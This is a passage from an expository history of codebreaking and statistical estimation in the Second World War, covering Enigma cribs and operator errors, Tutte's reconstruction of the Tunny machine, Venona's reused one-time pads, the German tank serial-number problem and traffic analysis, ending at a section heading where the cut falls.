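### Where the guesses came from

Many of the guesses came from messages the codebreakers had already read, because military writing is repetitive. Units addressed reports to the same officers in the same form, and stations with nothing to report said so in the same words every day. Weather reports were especially useful because they followed a fixed pattern and came at fixed times. The Germans also sent some messages in two ciphers, for instance when a warning had to reach both ships that carried Enigma and small craft that had only a simpler hand cipher. Codebreakers who had read the hand cipher version then had the plaintext of the Enigma message, sometimes nearly word for word.

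German weather messages once revealed part of the Enigma key. According to a Polish account that Welchman repeats, German airfields used a three-letter code to send weather information to aircraft from about the start of 1940. The Germans disguised the code by swapping letters in pairs, and the codebreakers discovered that the swaps were the same as that day's Enigma plugboard connections. The code was not hard to break, and it supplied about 47 of the 67 bits needed to specify the wheel order, wheel positions and plugboard.

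Operators also had careless habits when setting their wheels. John Herivel, who joined Bletchley Park in January 1940, imagined a tired operator setting up his machine for the day. After fixing the rings and putting the wheels in, the operator was supposed to turn the wheels to a random position before his first message. If he didn't bother, the three letters in the windows would be close to the day's ring setting, and he would send those letters unenciphered. Codebreakers could learn little from one such message. But all the operators in a network used the same ring setting, so the letters from several careless operators would cluster around it and reduce the 17,576 possible settings to perhaps a few dozen. For three months the codebreakers saw no cluster. Then, in May 1940, the Germans invaded France, operators were in a hurry, and the clusters appeared.

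The codebreakers called another kind of carelessness "cillies". After finishing a message, an operator sometimes left the wheels where they had stopped and sent those letters as the open setting for his next one. The codebreakers knew how long the first message was, so they could count back to its secret starting position. The result varied a little with the wheels in use, because different wheels moved their neighbours at different points. If one set of wheels gave a starting position that spelled three adjacent keys on the keyboard, or the beginning of a girl's name, both the position and the wheels were probably right. Each starting position also gave the codebreakers a few letters of known plaintext, because the operator had enciphered it at the head of his message. Turing lists cillies next to cribs as material for the bombe.

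Between May 1940 and the arrival of the bombes, which Welchman dates to about August or September, the section that worked on army and air force messages relied on cillies and the Herivel tip. He wrote that without the tip "we would have been defeated". After that the bombes did most of the searching, and each run began with a crib or with letters obtained from cillies. Reading one day's traffic supplied phrases to guess the next day, so a gap was dangerous, and Welchman thought a long one might have been disastrous.

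Breaking a key was worth the trouble because it let codebreakers read every message the network sent that day. By 1942, according to Copeland, Bletchley Park was reading about 39,000 Enigma messages a month. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, gives a peak of about 4,000 messages a day and reports that over 200 bombes were built during the war.

### Why the navy's messages took longer

Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* quotes a judgement that Turing was at first the only cryptographer who thought naval Enigma worth tackling. The navy's machine was almost the same as the army's. Naval operators chose from eight wheels instead of five, which raised the number of wheel orders from 60 to 336, but the main obstacle was how they told one another the wheels' starting position for each message.

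An army operator made up his own three letters and could choose them lazily. A naval operator took a three-letter group from a printed book and typed it at a basic position set by the daily key, which gave him the starting position for his message. He then disguised the group with printed tables that replaced pairs of letters, and sent the result. This procedure gave him no chance to be careless with the wheel settings. Turing had worked out how the system operated by the end of 1939, but he did not have the tables. Without them, codebreakers who found a day's plugboard from one crib still could not find the starting positions of the other messages. Turing had also devised a way of comparing messages so that the bombes had fewer wheel orders to try, but this too required the tables. The codebreakers could have reconstructed the tables from about a month of decrypted messages, but they needed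 the tables to decrypt those messages.

Captured documents solved this circular problem. On 4 March 1941, during a raid on the Lofoten Islands in Norway, British sailors boarded the armed trawler *Krebs* and took the naval keys for February. With those keys the codebreakers could read that month's messages and use them to rebuild the tables. In May and June the British navy seized more keys from two German weather ships and further documents from the submarine U-110. By August the codebreakers could read the main naval cipher without captured keys, usually within a few days.

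In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel. The codebreakers also lost their cribs when the U-boats adopted a new edition of the book they used to shorten weather reports, and they read almost nothing from these submarines until December. In October a British boarding party recovered the new book from U-559 as it sank in the Mediterranean. Two British sailors drowned while searching the submarine. Shore stations rebroadcast the U-boats' weather reports in a cipher that Bletchley Park could read, so the codebreakers could use the book to work out the exact text a submarine had typed into its Enigma, which gave them a crib.

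### The record

| | Wheel wiring, 1932–33 | Army and air force keys, 1940 onwards | Naval keys, 1941 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | The first six letters of 60 to 80 messages a day | A guessed phrase and its ciphertext, or the wheel settings that careless operators sent | A guessed phrase, often from a weather report or a message also sent in another cipher |
| Background knowledge | The commercial machine; the mathematics of permutations; two months of German keys and the operating instructions; operators' liking for triple letters | The wiring of five wheels, from the Poles; stock phrases and habits learned from earlier messages | The same wiring, plus three wheels taken from the enemy; captured keys and codebooks; letter-pair tables rebuilt from decrypted messages |
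| Labour or computing | One mathematician, about four months | Hand methods at first, then a growing number of bombes and a staff working round the clock | Bombes, and hand comparison of messages to reduce the wheel orders |
| Check | Intercepted messages turned into German, and the sample in the instructions came out correctly | A replica set to the proposed key produced German, first for one message and then for the rest of the day's traffic | The same |

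## How was the Tunny machine worked out without being seen?

The codebreakers who attacked Enigma had a commercial model to study, two months of stolen keys and, later, the Poles' replicas. Codebreakers had nothing comparable for the machine the German army began using in 1941 to encipher radio teleprinter messages. Bletchley Park called it Tunny and had worked out its design by early 1942. After Germany surrendered in 1945, Allied officers found two of the machines in Field Marshal Kesselring's communications train at Salzburg.

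A teleprinter sends each letter as five signals, each either on or off. Bletchley wrote these as crosses and dots, so T is ••••x and A is xx•••. Five signals have 32 combinations, enough for the alphabet and six others, such as the space between words. On the intercepts these six appeared as 3, 4, 8, 9, + and /, and nobody at Bletchley knew which was which. *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, a lecture by the senior codebreaker John Tiltman, describes how a faulty transmission identified them. On 22 July 1941 a fault in the German equipment turned the first signal of every letter into a dot. Each message opened with twelve unenciphered names, and Heinrich arrived as H/INRICH. E is x••••, so / had to be five dots. Theodor arrived as TH/O3OR, so 3 was D without its opening cross.

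The initials of the twelve names formed a twelve-letter indicator. The codebreakers guessed that it gave the starting positions of twelve wheels. If two messages had the same indicator, the machine had probably enciphered both with the same key. Codebreakers call such a pair a depth.

### Why a repeated key cancels

Tunny produced a long stream of key letters and added one to each letter of the message, signal by signal. Two matching signals make a dot and two different signals make a cross, so T (••••x) plus G (•x•xx) is R (•x•x•). Adding G again turns R back into T, so the receiving machine only had to add the same key.

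Here are two invented messages with the same invented key. The 9 stands for a space.

```
message about fuel       T A N K 9 F U E L
message about a bridge   B R I D G E 9 I S
key used for both        G P Z M F C T O J
fuel ciphertext          R Y X W D A Q B B
bridge ciphertext        A M Q Y Q K H V C
sum of the ciphertexts   D D R I V N A U Q
```

An eavesdropper has only the two ciphertexts but can add them together. The key appears twice in the sum and cancels, however random it is, so the last row is also the sum of the two messages.

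The eavesdropper now guesses that one message contains FUEL and adds the word to the last row at each position in turn. Starting at the fifth place, it gives W, J, a line feed and Y, which is nonsense. Starting at the sixth, it gives E, a space, I and S. This looks like the end of a word followed by IS, so the eavesdropper tries words ending in E. HOUSE would put X, L, E and a shift to figures in front of FUEL, while BRIDGE puts TANK and a space there. Each correct guess in one message exposes letters of the other, and those letters suggest the next guess.

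The sum of the two messages is the same as one message enciphered with the other as its key, much as a sender might use a passage from a book, so a long depth should have only one sensible solution. But the sum doesn't show which message belongs to which ciphertext, and swapping them gives a different key.

### Four thousand letters of key

Bletchley's early depths yielded only short, disconnected passages, and for each one the codebreakers had to work out again which text went with which ciphertext. Then, on 30 August 1941, they intercepted two very long messages with the indicator HQIBPEXEZMUG, one with 3,976 symbols and the other with about 500 more. According to some histories, the messages went from Athens to Vienna, but Copeland, in *Colossus*, places the experimental link between Berlin and Athens or Salonika. Tiltman, who worked on the intercepts himself, wrote that they went from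 Vienna to Athens, and his account is probably the best evidence.

Both messages contained the same report. According to Copeland, atmospheric noise had spoiled the first transmission, and the receiving operator asked for a repeat. The sender reset his wheels to the same starting position and typed the report again, with different spacing, abbreviations and mistakes. If he had typed it identically, the sum of the ciphertexts would have been five dots at every place, and Bletchley would have learned nothing.

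Tiltman began by guessing words. In Copeland's example, adding GEHEIM ("secret") to the sum at places 83 to 88 produced ERATTA. Tiltman took this to be part of MILITAERATTACHE, and the longer word gave him more of the other message. The text turned out to be a report for the German military attaché in Athens, which fits his guess.

The work became much easier once Tiltman realised that the texts were nearly the same. If the sender leaves out one space when retyping the report, the retyped text runs one place ahead of the original from then on. A codebreaker who knows one letter of the original can add it to the sum at that place to get the matching letter of the retyped text, which is also the next letter of the original. Adding that letter to the next place in the sum gives the one after it, and so on until the sender's next slip. By the end, the two texts were more than a hundred letters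 out of step, so he could read well ahead in one message from what he already had of the other.

He reached the end of the shorter message in about ten days. One of the texts stopped there, so it had to belong to the shorter ciphertext. Adding each text to its own ciphertext gave him 3,976 consecutive letters of key, with a few doubtful stretches, mostly of three letters or fewer.

### The wheel with 41 positions

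For about four months, Bletchley's Research Section could not work out what kind of machine had produced this key. It studied the key as five streams of dots and crosses, one for each signal in a letter. It wrongly assumed that each stream was the sum of two or more wheels that repeated regularly after a small number of steps.

Major Gerry Morgan gave a copy to William Tutte, a young chemist turned mathematician who worked under him, and asked him to see what he could do with it. Tutte recalled in *FISH and I*, a 1998 lecture, that he had been taught to write out a cipher text in rows of a fixed length and look for repeats. If a wheel has 41 positions, rows of 41 put the same position in the same column each time.

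He used the indicators to choose a row length. In each indicator, eleven letters seemed to have 25 possible values and the last only 23, so wheels with 25 or 23 positions were worth trying. He tried 575, the product of the two, because it would reveal a wheel of either size. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy".

Bill Tutte wrote out one stream in seven rows of 575 and found no unusual number of repeats directly below one another. But he noticed many on a diagonal, where a pattern in one row reappeared in the next row one place over. Rows of 574 would line these up, and when he tried that length, he found many repeats of five or six signs. Since 574 is 2 × 7 × 41, he then tried 41, which gave an even better result.

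A wheel of 41, which Tutte called chi, accounted for only part of the stream. To separate it from the rest, the codebreakers could compare neighbouring columns of the 41-wide table. Every sign in a column has the same chi sign added to it. What remained of the stream tended to repeat itself, with each sign the same as the one before about three times in four. So if the chi wheel has the same sign at two neighbouring positions, the two columns agree in about three rows out of four, and if its signs differ, they agree in about one row out of four. The key filled about 97 rows, so the choice was between roughly 73 agreements and 24, which chance would hardly ever confuse. Going round all 41 columns in this way gives the whole wheel. (The Research Section counted groups of five columns and later saw that pairs would have done.)

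With the chi wheel removed, the remaining stream was a repeating pattern of 43 signs, with some signs extended over two or more places. Tutte concluded that it came from a second wheel, psi, which sometimes moved on and sometimes stood still. The earlier search had failed because these pauses kept the pattern from repeating at regular intervals.

The rest of the section then helped split the other four streams in the same way. The chi wheels had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, and the psi wheels had 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59. All five psi wheels paused at the same moments, so one mechanism had to control them. The codebreakers combined the evidence from the five streams into one record of moves and pauses, and found that it also followed a repeating pattern. The pattern came from a wheel of 37 positions, and some of its signs were drawn out because that wheel sometimes paused. Another wheel,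 with 61 positions, controlled those pauses. That made twelve wheels, one for each letter of the indicator.

Together the twelve wheels had about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ starting positions, far too many to try. Tutte succeeded because he could find one wheel at a time. There was also very strong evidence that his solution was right, because 501 pins, each of which the Germans could set to dot or cross, accounted for a key of nearly 20,000 dots and crosses.

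### What was luck

Tutte was lucky that 574 is a multiple of 41, since only about one number in fourteen is a multiple of 41 or next to one. But he pointed out that he would otherwise have gone on to the other streams. The last of them came partly from a wheel of 23, as the indicators had suggested, so his original row length of 575, a multiple of 23, would have worked there. He thought people would then have credited him with "pure analytic reasoning".

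The German mistakes mattered more. Tutte named two, the long depth and the patterns on the psi wheels, which had too many runs of three or more identical signs. He thought the Germans could have got away with either mistake alone. Some evidence supports this. Early in 1942 Bletchley obtained about 1,000 letters of key from another depth, but the method failed on it because the Germans had by then corrected the psi patterns.

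Once the codebreakers knew the design, they needed much less key to find the wheel patterns for another period. Passages of about 500 and 300 letters, which they read from a depth of July 1941, were enough. In July 1942 Turing devised a method that also worked on the improved patterns. The codebreaker guessed a place where the psi wheels had stood still, which was right about half the time, and looked only at how the key changed there. If the guess was right, any change came from the chi wheels alone. Because the chi wheels repeat, one guess fills in about 85 signs across 500 letters of key, according to Copeland. A wrong guess eventually produces a contradiction by putting a dot and a cross in the same place.

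### Setting the wheels with a slight bias

In October 1942 the Germans replaced the indicators with numbers that referred to a book of settings. Bletchley could still get wheel patterns from an occasional depth, but it no longer knew where the wheels had started for the remaining messages. In November Tutte found a way to calculate the starting positions from the ciphertext alone.

He added two of the five streams together and recorded only whether each sign differed from the one before, using a dot for no change. He calculated that this record would be about 70 percent dots for the psi wheels, because they paused so often, and about 60 percent for German military text. The two cancel where they are alike, so the ciphertext's record matches the chi wheels' record in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent, of places. If the chi wheels' starting position is wrong, the records match half the time.

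The two chi wheels involved have 41 × 31, or 1,271, combined positions. In a message of 10,000 letters, a wrong position scores about 5,000 agreements, give or take 50, and the right one scores about 5,400, so it stands out clearly. In a message of 1,000 letters, the right position scores about 540, and around seven wrong ones would do as well by chance. The method therefore needed long messages and a great deal of counting. Copeland reports that the mathematician Max Newman estimated a single long message would take perhaps several hundred years by hand. Newman proposed electronic counters, which led to Colossus, the first large-scale electronic computer. Bletchley had ten of them by April 1945.

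### Reused pages of a one-time pad

The Soviet intelligence services used one-time pads, which are unbreakable if each page of random key is used for only one message. American codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia nevertheless read some of their wartime telegrams, in a project later called Venona. NSA's *VENONA An Overview* reports that the producer of the KGB's pads made about 35,000 duplicate pages. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suggests that this was probably due to wartime pressure as the German army approached Moscow. The Soviets distributed the copies so that no user noticed.

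Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, started the project on 1 February 1943. That October Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found signs of repeated key in the trade messages. The codebreakers then had to find which messages made up a depth. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein realised that each KGB message included a group of its own key, unenciphered. If two messages had the same group in the same place, they had used the same page of key.

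The clerks had used a codebook to turn Russian words and phrases into numbers, then added the pad's numbers to those. After removing the pad's numbers, the codebreakers still had to work out what each code number meant from the messages where it occurred. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, read his first phrase in July 1946, from a telegram nearly two years old. That December he read a list of scientists working on the atomic bomb.

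The share that the analysts could read depended largely on how many pages the Soviets had reused. NSA's *Venona Story* gives these figures for the KGB's messages to Moscow:

| Messages | Share readable |
|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8 percent |
| New York, 1943 | 15 percent |
| New York, 1944 | 49 percent |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5 percent |

Many of the readable messages still had gaps. The translators marked a gap "unrecovered" if more text might have filled it, and "unrecoverable" if the clerk had used a page that nobody used again. Finding a matching page did not guarantee a translation. By August 1958 the analysts had matched 3,116 KGB messages and issued 1,266 translations, according to Benson (1995), a classified history that the NSA later released.

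The project ended on 1 October 1980, after more than 37 years and about 3,000 translations. The Soviets had an agent, Bill Weisband, in Arlington Hall's Russian section from 1945 and learned of the project early, but they could not take back telegrams the Americans had already collected.

The translations referred to people by covernames. Working out who those people were was a separate problem, and the answers were harder to check than a decryption, because a wrong key produces gibberish while a wrong name can still fit the sentence. According to NSA, one translation identified the covername BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, who spied on the atomic bomb project. Someone later corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist.

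### The record

| | Tunny's design, 1941–42 | Soviet telegrams, 1943–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | Two versions of one report with the same key | Pairs of telegrams with the same page of a one-time pad |
| Background knowledge | The teleprinter code; military German; which letters appeared in the indicators | Russian; American documents that the telegrams quoted, for use as cribs; after 1953, a partly burned codebook |
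| Labour or computing | Ten days for Tiltman, then about four months for the Research Section, all by hand | Small teams for 37 years; in 1957, twelve people in the United States and slightly more in Britain |
| Check | 501 pins reproduced nearly 20,000 signs of key, and the design later turned other messages into German | The text made sense in Russian and matched the quoted documents; FBI inquiries tested the names |

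## How did serial numbers reveal German tank production?

American analysts in London studied captured equipment, and statisticians later turned one of their problems into a textbook exercise, the German tank problem. A factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total, N. The enemy captures k tanks at random, and the highest number among them is m. The task is to estimate N from k and m.

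According to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023), Turing and the American mathematician Andrew Gleason discussed a version of this problem in a Washington restaurant in 1942. They considered how best to estimate the number of taxis in a town from a few licence numbers.

### The average gap

Suppose the captured tanks are numbered 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89, an example from Futility Closet's *The German Tank Problem* (2016). There are at least 89 tanks and probably more, since capturing the last one would take luck. The average gap in the captured numbers gives an estimate of how many more. There are 20 missing numbers below 21, then 13, 6, 17 and 28 between the captured tanks, which makes 84 in five gaps, an average of 16.8.

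France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, a paper on drones that search for the source of a smell, points out that nothing distinguishes the unseen stretch above the highest number from the gaps below it. The best guess is therefore that it is about 16.8 numbers long too, which puts the total at 105.8, or about 106. In general, k captured tanks leave m − k missing numbers in k gaps, so

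estimate of N = m + (m − k)/k = m + m/k − 1

*Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the same formula from the average value of the highest serial number among k tanks captured out of N, which is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With 100 tanks and five captures, that average is about 84. Setting the expression equal to the highest number observed and solving for N gives the formula. Its estimates are right on average, and they vary less than those of any other formula for which that is true.

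The formula uses only the highest serial number and the number of captures, so 1, 2, 3, 4 and 89 would give the same answer. The lower numbers add no information about the total because, once the highest is known to be 89, any four lower numbers are equally likely, whatever the total. They are still useful for checking the assumptions. A sample of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 89 would suggest that the captures weren't random or that one of the labels was false.

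The variance of the estimate is (N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2)), where N is the number of tanks and k is the number captured. For 106 tanks and five captures, the standard deviation is about 18, so the estimate is typically off by about a sixth. With 20 captures, the standard deviation falls to about 5. Quadrupling the sample cuts the error to roughly a quarter, whereas it would only halve the error of an ordinary average. The total can't be below 89, the highest captured number, but it could be well above it. If there were more than 160 tanks, the chance that five random captures would all have numbers of 89 or lower would be less than one in twenty.

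Simon uses Bayes' rule to give every possible total a probability. If there are N tanks, the chance of capturing one particular tank is 1/N, and the chance of capturing a particular set of k tanks falls roughly as 1/Nᵏ. Each further capture therefore makes large totals less likely relative to smaller ones that are still possible. In Simon's example, the captured tanks are numbered 3, 14 and 15, and the analyst first treats every total up to 35 as equally likely. After the captures are taken into account, the median is 19, the total has about an 80 percent chance of lying between 15 and 25, and the chance that it exceeds 30 is 6.6 percent. Simon had drawn the numbers from a population of 20. Raising the upper limit from 35 to 70 moves the median only to 20. Nine more captures narrow the range to 19 or 20.

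A single captured tank gives the analyst very little information. If its number is 89, the formula gives an estimate of 177, but even if there were 1,780 tanks, a number of 89 or lower would turn up one time in twenty. The chance of drawing 89 falls only as 1/N, where N is the total, so the answer depends largely on the analyst's starting assumptions. If the analyst begins by treating every total up to 1,000 as equally likely, the median total is about 300. If the limit is 10,000, it is about 940. With all five tanks from the first example, the median is 105 under either limit.

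### Working out what the numbers meant

The formula assumes a single list of numbers that starts at 1 and has no gaps, which the London analysts didn't have. The statistician Leo Goodman published the formula only in 1952. Ruggles and Brodie give no general formula, and most of their paper describes how the analysts found out which numbers ran in sequence, who had made each item and when.

The analysts started with markings that British experts had collected from about 2,000 tyres, found on aircraft shot down over Britain and in supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre bore the maker's name, a serial number and two letters that stood for the date. Makers coded the date to hide a tyre's age from customers, not for wartime security. One letter had up to twelve variants, so it had to be the month. If a maker numbered its tyres in one rising series, sorting them by number put the month letters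 in chronological order.

Some of the codes were easy to guess. Fulda used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for January to December, and Dunlop used DUNLOP ARBEIT backwards. Continental, the largest maker, used the twelve letters of Braunschweig, but they appeared scrambled when the tyres were sorted by serial number. The analysts at first thought an anagram unlikely, because staff would have needed a code book to read it. But if the letters stood for the months in their normal order, the factory must have numbered its tyres in scattered monthly batches. With more tyres, the analysts found that the gaps in serial numbers between months varied no more than the gaps within them. The numbers therefore formed one continuous series, and the code was an anagram.

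The sample also contained too many aircraft tyres, which made up nearly 60 percent of it but only 15 percent of production, because so many had come from aircraft shot down over Britain. Once the analysts separated these from the truck tyres, each large maker's share of the sample matched its estimated share of output. They estimated 175,500 tyres a month for early 1943. German records show an average of 186,100 a month for that year, while Allied intelligence had estimated between 900,000 and 1,200,000.

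The numbers on tank chassis were harder to use. Each type of tank had its own series, and the Mark II series started at 20,000. If the five tanks in the example had been Mark IIs numbered 20,021 to 20,089, the formula would have given about 24,100 tanks. Clark and colleagues have a version for a series with an unknown start. It uses the spread s between the lowest and highest numbers:

estimate of N = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

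Here the spread is 68 and the estimate is 101.

The German authorities also gave each maker bands of numbers, and a new model always started in a new block of 100. When production of a model stopped partway through a block, the rest of the block's numbers went unused. The analysts detected these gaps from the last two digits of the serial numbers. If every block had been full, about 25 percent of the sample would have fallen in each quarter of the block. For the Mark II, the shares from the lowest quarter to the highest were 42, 33, 15 and 10 percent. If the lowest quarter was always full, the factories used only about 60 numbers in each 100, so counting every number would have overstated production by about two thirds.

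After 1940 the Germans replaced makers' names with three-letter codes for security, but many other clues remained. Each firm had its own style of nameplate, and Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old plate and stamped "bqo" on it. Army inspectors also kept the same personal stamps. When a test rocket fell in Sweden, the analysts found the stamp of inspector 109 on its nozzle. Their files showed the same stamp on heavy shells with the maker's code "aux". Other inspectors' stamps linked "aux" to an older mark, "P*", which had appeared on a special anti-aircraft shell that only Polte in Magdeburg made. German evidence after the war confirmed that Polte had made the part.

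### How good were the tank estimates?

The first tank report put total German production at no more than 14,000, while the accepted estimate was about 40,000. For 1942 it gave 3,400 tanks instead of 18,000. Ruggles and Brodie later compared monthly figures with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry:

| Month | Serial numbers | British and American intelligence | German records | Error of serial-number estimate |
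|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | 39% too high |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | 10% too low |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | 4% too low |

The comparison slightly favours the serial-number estimates, because the analysts started in 1943 and were estimating past production, while the intelligence estimates all come from one report of August 1942. Even so, the intelligence estimates were four to eight times too high.

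Intelligence agencies usually extrapolated from prewar output or multiplied the number of German divisions by the standard equipment of each. In early 1942, for example, analysts in Washington credited the 18 armoured divisions that had invaded Russia with 7,540 tanks. The generally accepted figure is 3,200, according to the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*. Reports from agents and prisoners were contradictory enough to support almost any figure. Ruggles and Brodie wrote that analysts fell back on what seemed reasonable, and blamed the inflated tank figures on a belief in German invincibility.

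Popular accounts often give a much more impressive result. Neatorama's *How the Allies Used Math to Figure Out Nazi Germany's Tank Production* (2010) quotes an estimate of 246 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942, compared with a true figure of 245 and an intelligence estimate of about 1,400. These numbers come from *How a statistical formula won the war* (2006), a Guardian column by the economist Gavyn Davies, who wrote that he loved the story "mainly because it is said to be true".

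Ruggles and Brodie give no such average. But the three months in the table average 246.7 for the serial numbers, 245 for the German records and 1,367 for intelligence, which is probably where the popular figures come from. If so, the match is mostly luck, because an overestimate of 47 tanks in one month nearly cancels underestimates of 27 and 15 in the other two. Now I Know's *Tanks for the Info* credits the Guardian for the same story but gives 255 and 256, most likely a copying mistake. The Guardian column also said that the serial numbers came from captured Mark V tanks, according to Isegoria's *How a statistical formula won the war* (2006). That doesn't fit the dates, since the older of the two Mark Vs that the London analysts examined was built around March 1943.

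### Gearboxes and tyre moulds

The analysts later found that gearbox numbers were easier to use than chassis numbers. Each type of tank had gearboxes numbered in only one or two unbroken series, so the analysts could update an estimate from one or two new tanks, after allowing for replacement gearboxes. By January 1945 they knew how many Mark V tanks Germany had produced in November 1944.

Shortly before the Allied landings in France in June 1944, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building Panther (Mark V) tanks in large numbers. Analysts had only two to examine, one from Russia and one from Sicily. But each tank had 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre was marked with the number of its mould, so the two tanks gave the analysts 96 mould numbers.

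All the tyres on the tank from Russia came from one plant and had mould numbers from 1 to 9, each of which appeared at least three times. If the plant had used a tenth mould equally often, the chance of missing it in 48 tyres would have been about 1 in 160. The tyres on the tank from Sicily came from three companies. One company's highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between its numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated 80 moulds, which is also what the formula gives.

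British manufacturers then told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce in a day. After subtracting replacements, the analysts calculated that there were enough wheels for 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. They got a similar figure by comparing the number of moulds with known output for other types of tank. German records show that the actual figure was 276. The estimate depended on the tank factories using all the wheels that the moulds could produce, and they evidently came close.

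### Where the estimates were poor

The same assumption failed for the V-1 flying bomb. The numbers on finished bombs were too complicated to use, so the analysts counted components. They estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944, when Germany probably completed no more than 6,000. Factories had made the components, but a shortage of sheet metal held up assembly. The analysts knew their figures didn't match the rate of launches but couldn't explain why.

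The V-2 rocket had a simple continuous series of serial numbers, and the analysts estimated its output from as few as seven rockets and never more than 25. Two of their last estimates, of 1,100 and 700 rockets, matched the German figures exactly. But their first report gave a minimum of 670 when Germany had made 1,900. The Germans had numbered the early experimental rockets in a separate series and used them up in tests, so none of those numbers reached the analysts.

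For trucks, the analysts had about 4,000 markings from an industry with almost 50 producers. Their estimate for 1942 was 22 percent above the German figure overall and about 55 percent above it for heavy trucks, although Ruggles and Brodie suspected that the German figures left out civilian vehicles. Earlier intelligence estimates had been around 200,000 trucks a year, two and a half times the German figure.

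The worst estimates were for assault guns, which are guns mounted on tank chassis. The analysts underestimated production by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943, mainly because collectors in the field neglected these vehicles. Ruggles and Brodie mention one collector with a reputation for being "Panther-happy". The guns' own serial numbers indicated the correct level of production, but the analysts didn't adopt those figures.

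### Numbers that skip, restart or lie

Because the formula relies on the highest serial number, one false number can make the estimate badly wrong. If the tank numbered 89 had been labeled 989, the estimate would have been about 1,186. An analyst would probably notice, because with that many tanks, four of the five would hardly ever have numbers of 60 or lower. Goodman devised a test for this kind of unevenness.

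Careful falsification is harder to detect. If a factory skipped half its numbers at random, the captured numbers would still be spread evenly, but the estimate would be twice the true figure. Analysts could discover this only from other evidence, such as gearbox numbers. The Germans could have hidden their production this way, but they needed orderly numbers to manage spare parts. Simon suggests that a maker could add decoy markings that only it can recognise. According to Lee and Miller's *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* (2022), many companies now use formulas to generate serial numbers that don't reveal such information.

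Even genuine serial numbers can give a misleading estimate if the captures aren't independent. If an army unit received ten tanks straight from the factory, their numbers would be close together, and capturing all ten would add little more information than capturing one. The formula would still count them as ten observations, making the estimate look far more precise than it was.

The method has also helped to estimate what share of a set of documents had leaked. In November 2010 WikiLeaks began to publish more than 250,000 cables from American embassies to the State Department. *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure* (Gill and Spirling, 2015) treated the cables' index numbers as a random sample from a numbered series. Three versions of the estimate, one of them Bayesian, gave similar results, and Gill and Spirling concluded that WikiLeaks had obtained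 about 5 percent of all the cables. That would put the total at around five million, but only officials know the true number.

### The record

| | Panther output, February 1944 | V-2 output, September 1944 to February 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | Mould numbers on 96 tyres from two tanks | Numbers and dates on parts of at most 25 rockets |
| Background knowledge | Tyre makers' numbering habits; the daily output of a mould, from British manufacturers; output of other tanks | The continuous numbering of finished rockets; files of markings from other German equipment |
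| Labour or computing | Sorting and arithmetic by hand | The same, with reports about two weeks after the period they covered |
| Check | A second calculation from other tanks, then German records | German records after the war |

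## What can be learned from messages that cannot be read?

Just as the London analysts learned about German factories from markings on the outside of tanks and tyres, traffic analysts learn from messages without reading them. Traffic analysts record each message's sender, recipient, time, frequency and length, all without needing the key. Radio stations identify themselves with short call signs, which operators usually send unenciphered so that the right station knows to listen.

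Listeners can also measure the direction a signal comes from. Analysts draw a line in that direction from each of two listening stations in different places, and the lines cross at the transmitter. Oleson (2021), in *Breaking of JN-25*, explains that if the bearings changed, the transmitter was on a ship or aircraft, and analysts could work out its direction and speed. At a range of 300 kilometres, an error of two degrees moves the crossing point by about 10 kilometres, so the method can place a fleet in a particular port but can't identify its berth.

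### A chain of command from ten messages

Here is an invented log of one morning's enciphered traffic among six stations. Length is in groups of five letters.

```
time    from  to   length
05:50   R4    M2     40
05:55   T9    M2     35
06:05   B6    M2     45
06:30   M2    X1    120
06:40   Q5    X1     90
07:10   X1    M2    200
07:14   X1    Q5    200
07:30   M2    R4     60
07:34   M2    T9     60
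07:38   M2    B6     60
```

If every station except the top one has exactly one superior, six stations can form a chain of command in 6⁵, or 7,776, ways, which is about 13 bits of uncertainty. If stations talk only to their direct superiors and subordinates, the list of who contacts whom narrows these to six, one for each station that might be at the top.

The times and lengths of the messages indicate most of the remaining chain of command. M2 received messages of 40, 35 and 45 groups and then sent X1 exactly 120, the sum of the three, so it probably passed on three reports. X1 sent M2 and Q5 200 groups each within four minutes, which looks like one order to two subordinates. M2 then sent messages of equal length to R4, T9 and B6. X1 is therefore probably the headquarters, with M2 and Q5 below it and the other three below M2.

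The analyst still doesn't know what the order was. The assumption about who talks to whom could also be wrong, since M2 might be a relay station for a headquarters without a radio. More days of traffic help. If the call signs change at midnight but three stations again report to a fourth just before six, the analyst can match the new call signs to the old ones. Once the routine is familiar, a sudden rise in traffic or an unusual silence suggests something is about to happen.

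At Bletchley Park, Knox set Welchman to work on call signs, which MacTutor's *William Gordon Welchman* describes as comparatively low-level research. Welchman soon realised that he was looking at an entire communication system serving the German army and air force. Each Enigma message began with an unenciphered preamble, and a group of letters in it showed which network's key the operator had used. Welchman sorted the messages by these groups and marked the networks in different colours, which is how one of the most important air force keys became known as Red. The sorting was essential because Zygalski's punched sheets worked only on messages with the same key.

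Clerks in the codebreaking huts continued to log and cross-index every intercept. Codes and Ciphers' *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park* notes that these records helped the codebreakers find cribs and "kisses" (messages the Germans had sent twice in different keys). In turn, a decrypted message could identify the unit behind a call sign.

### A call sign at Jutland

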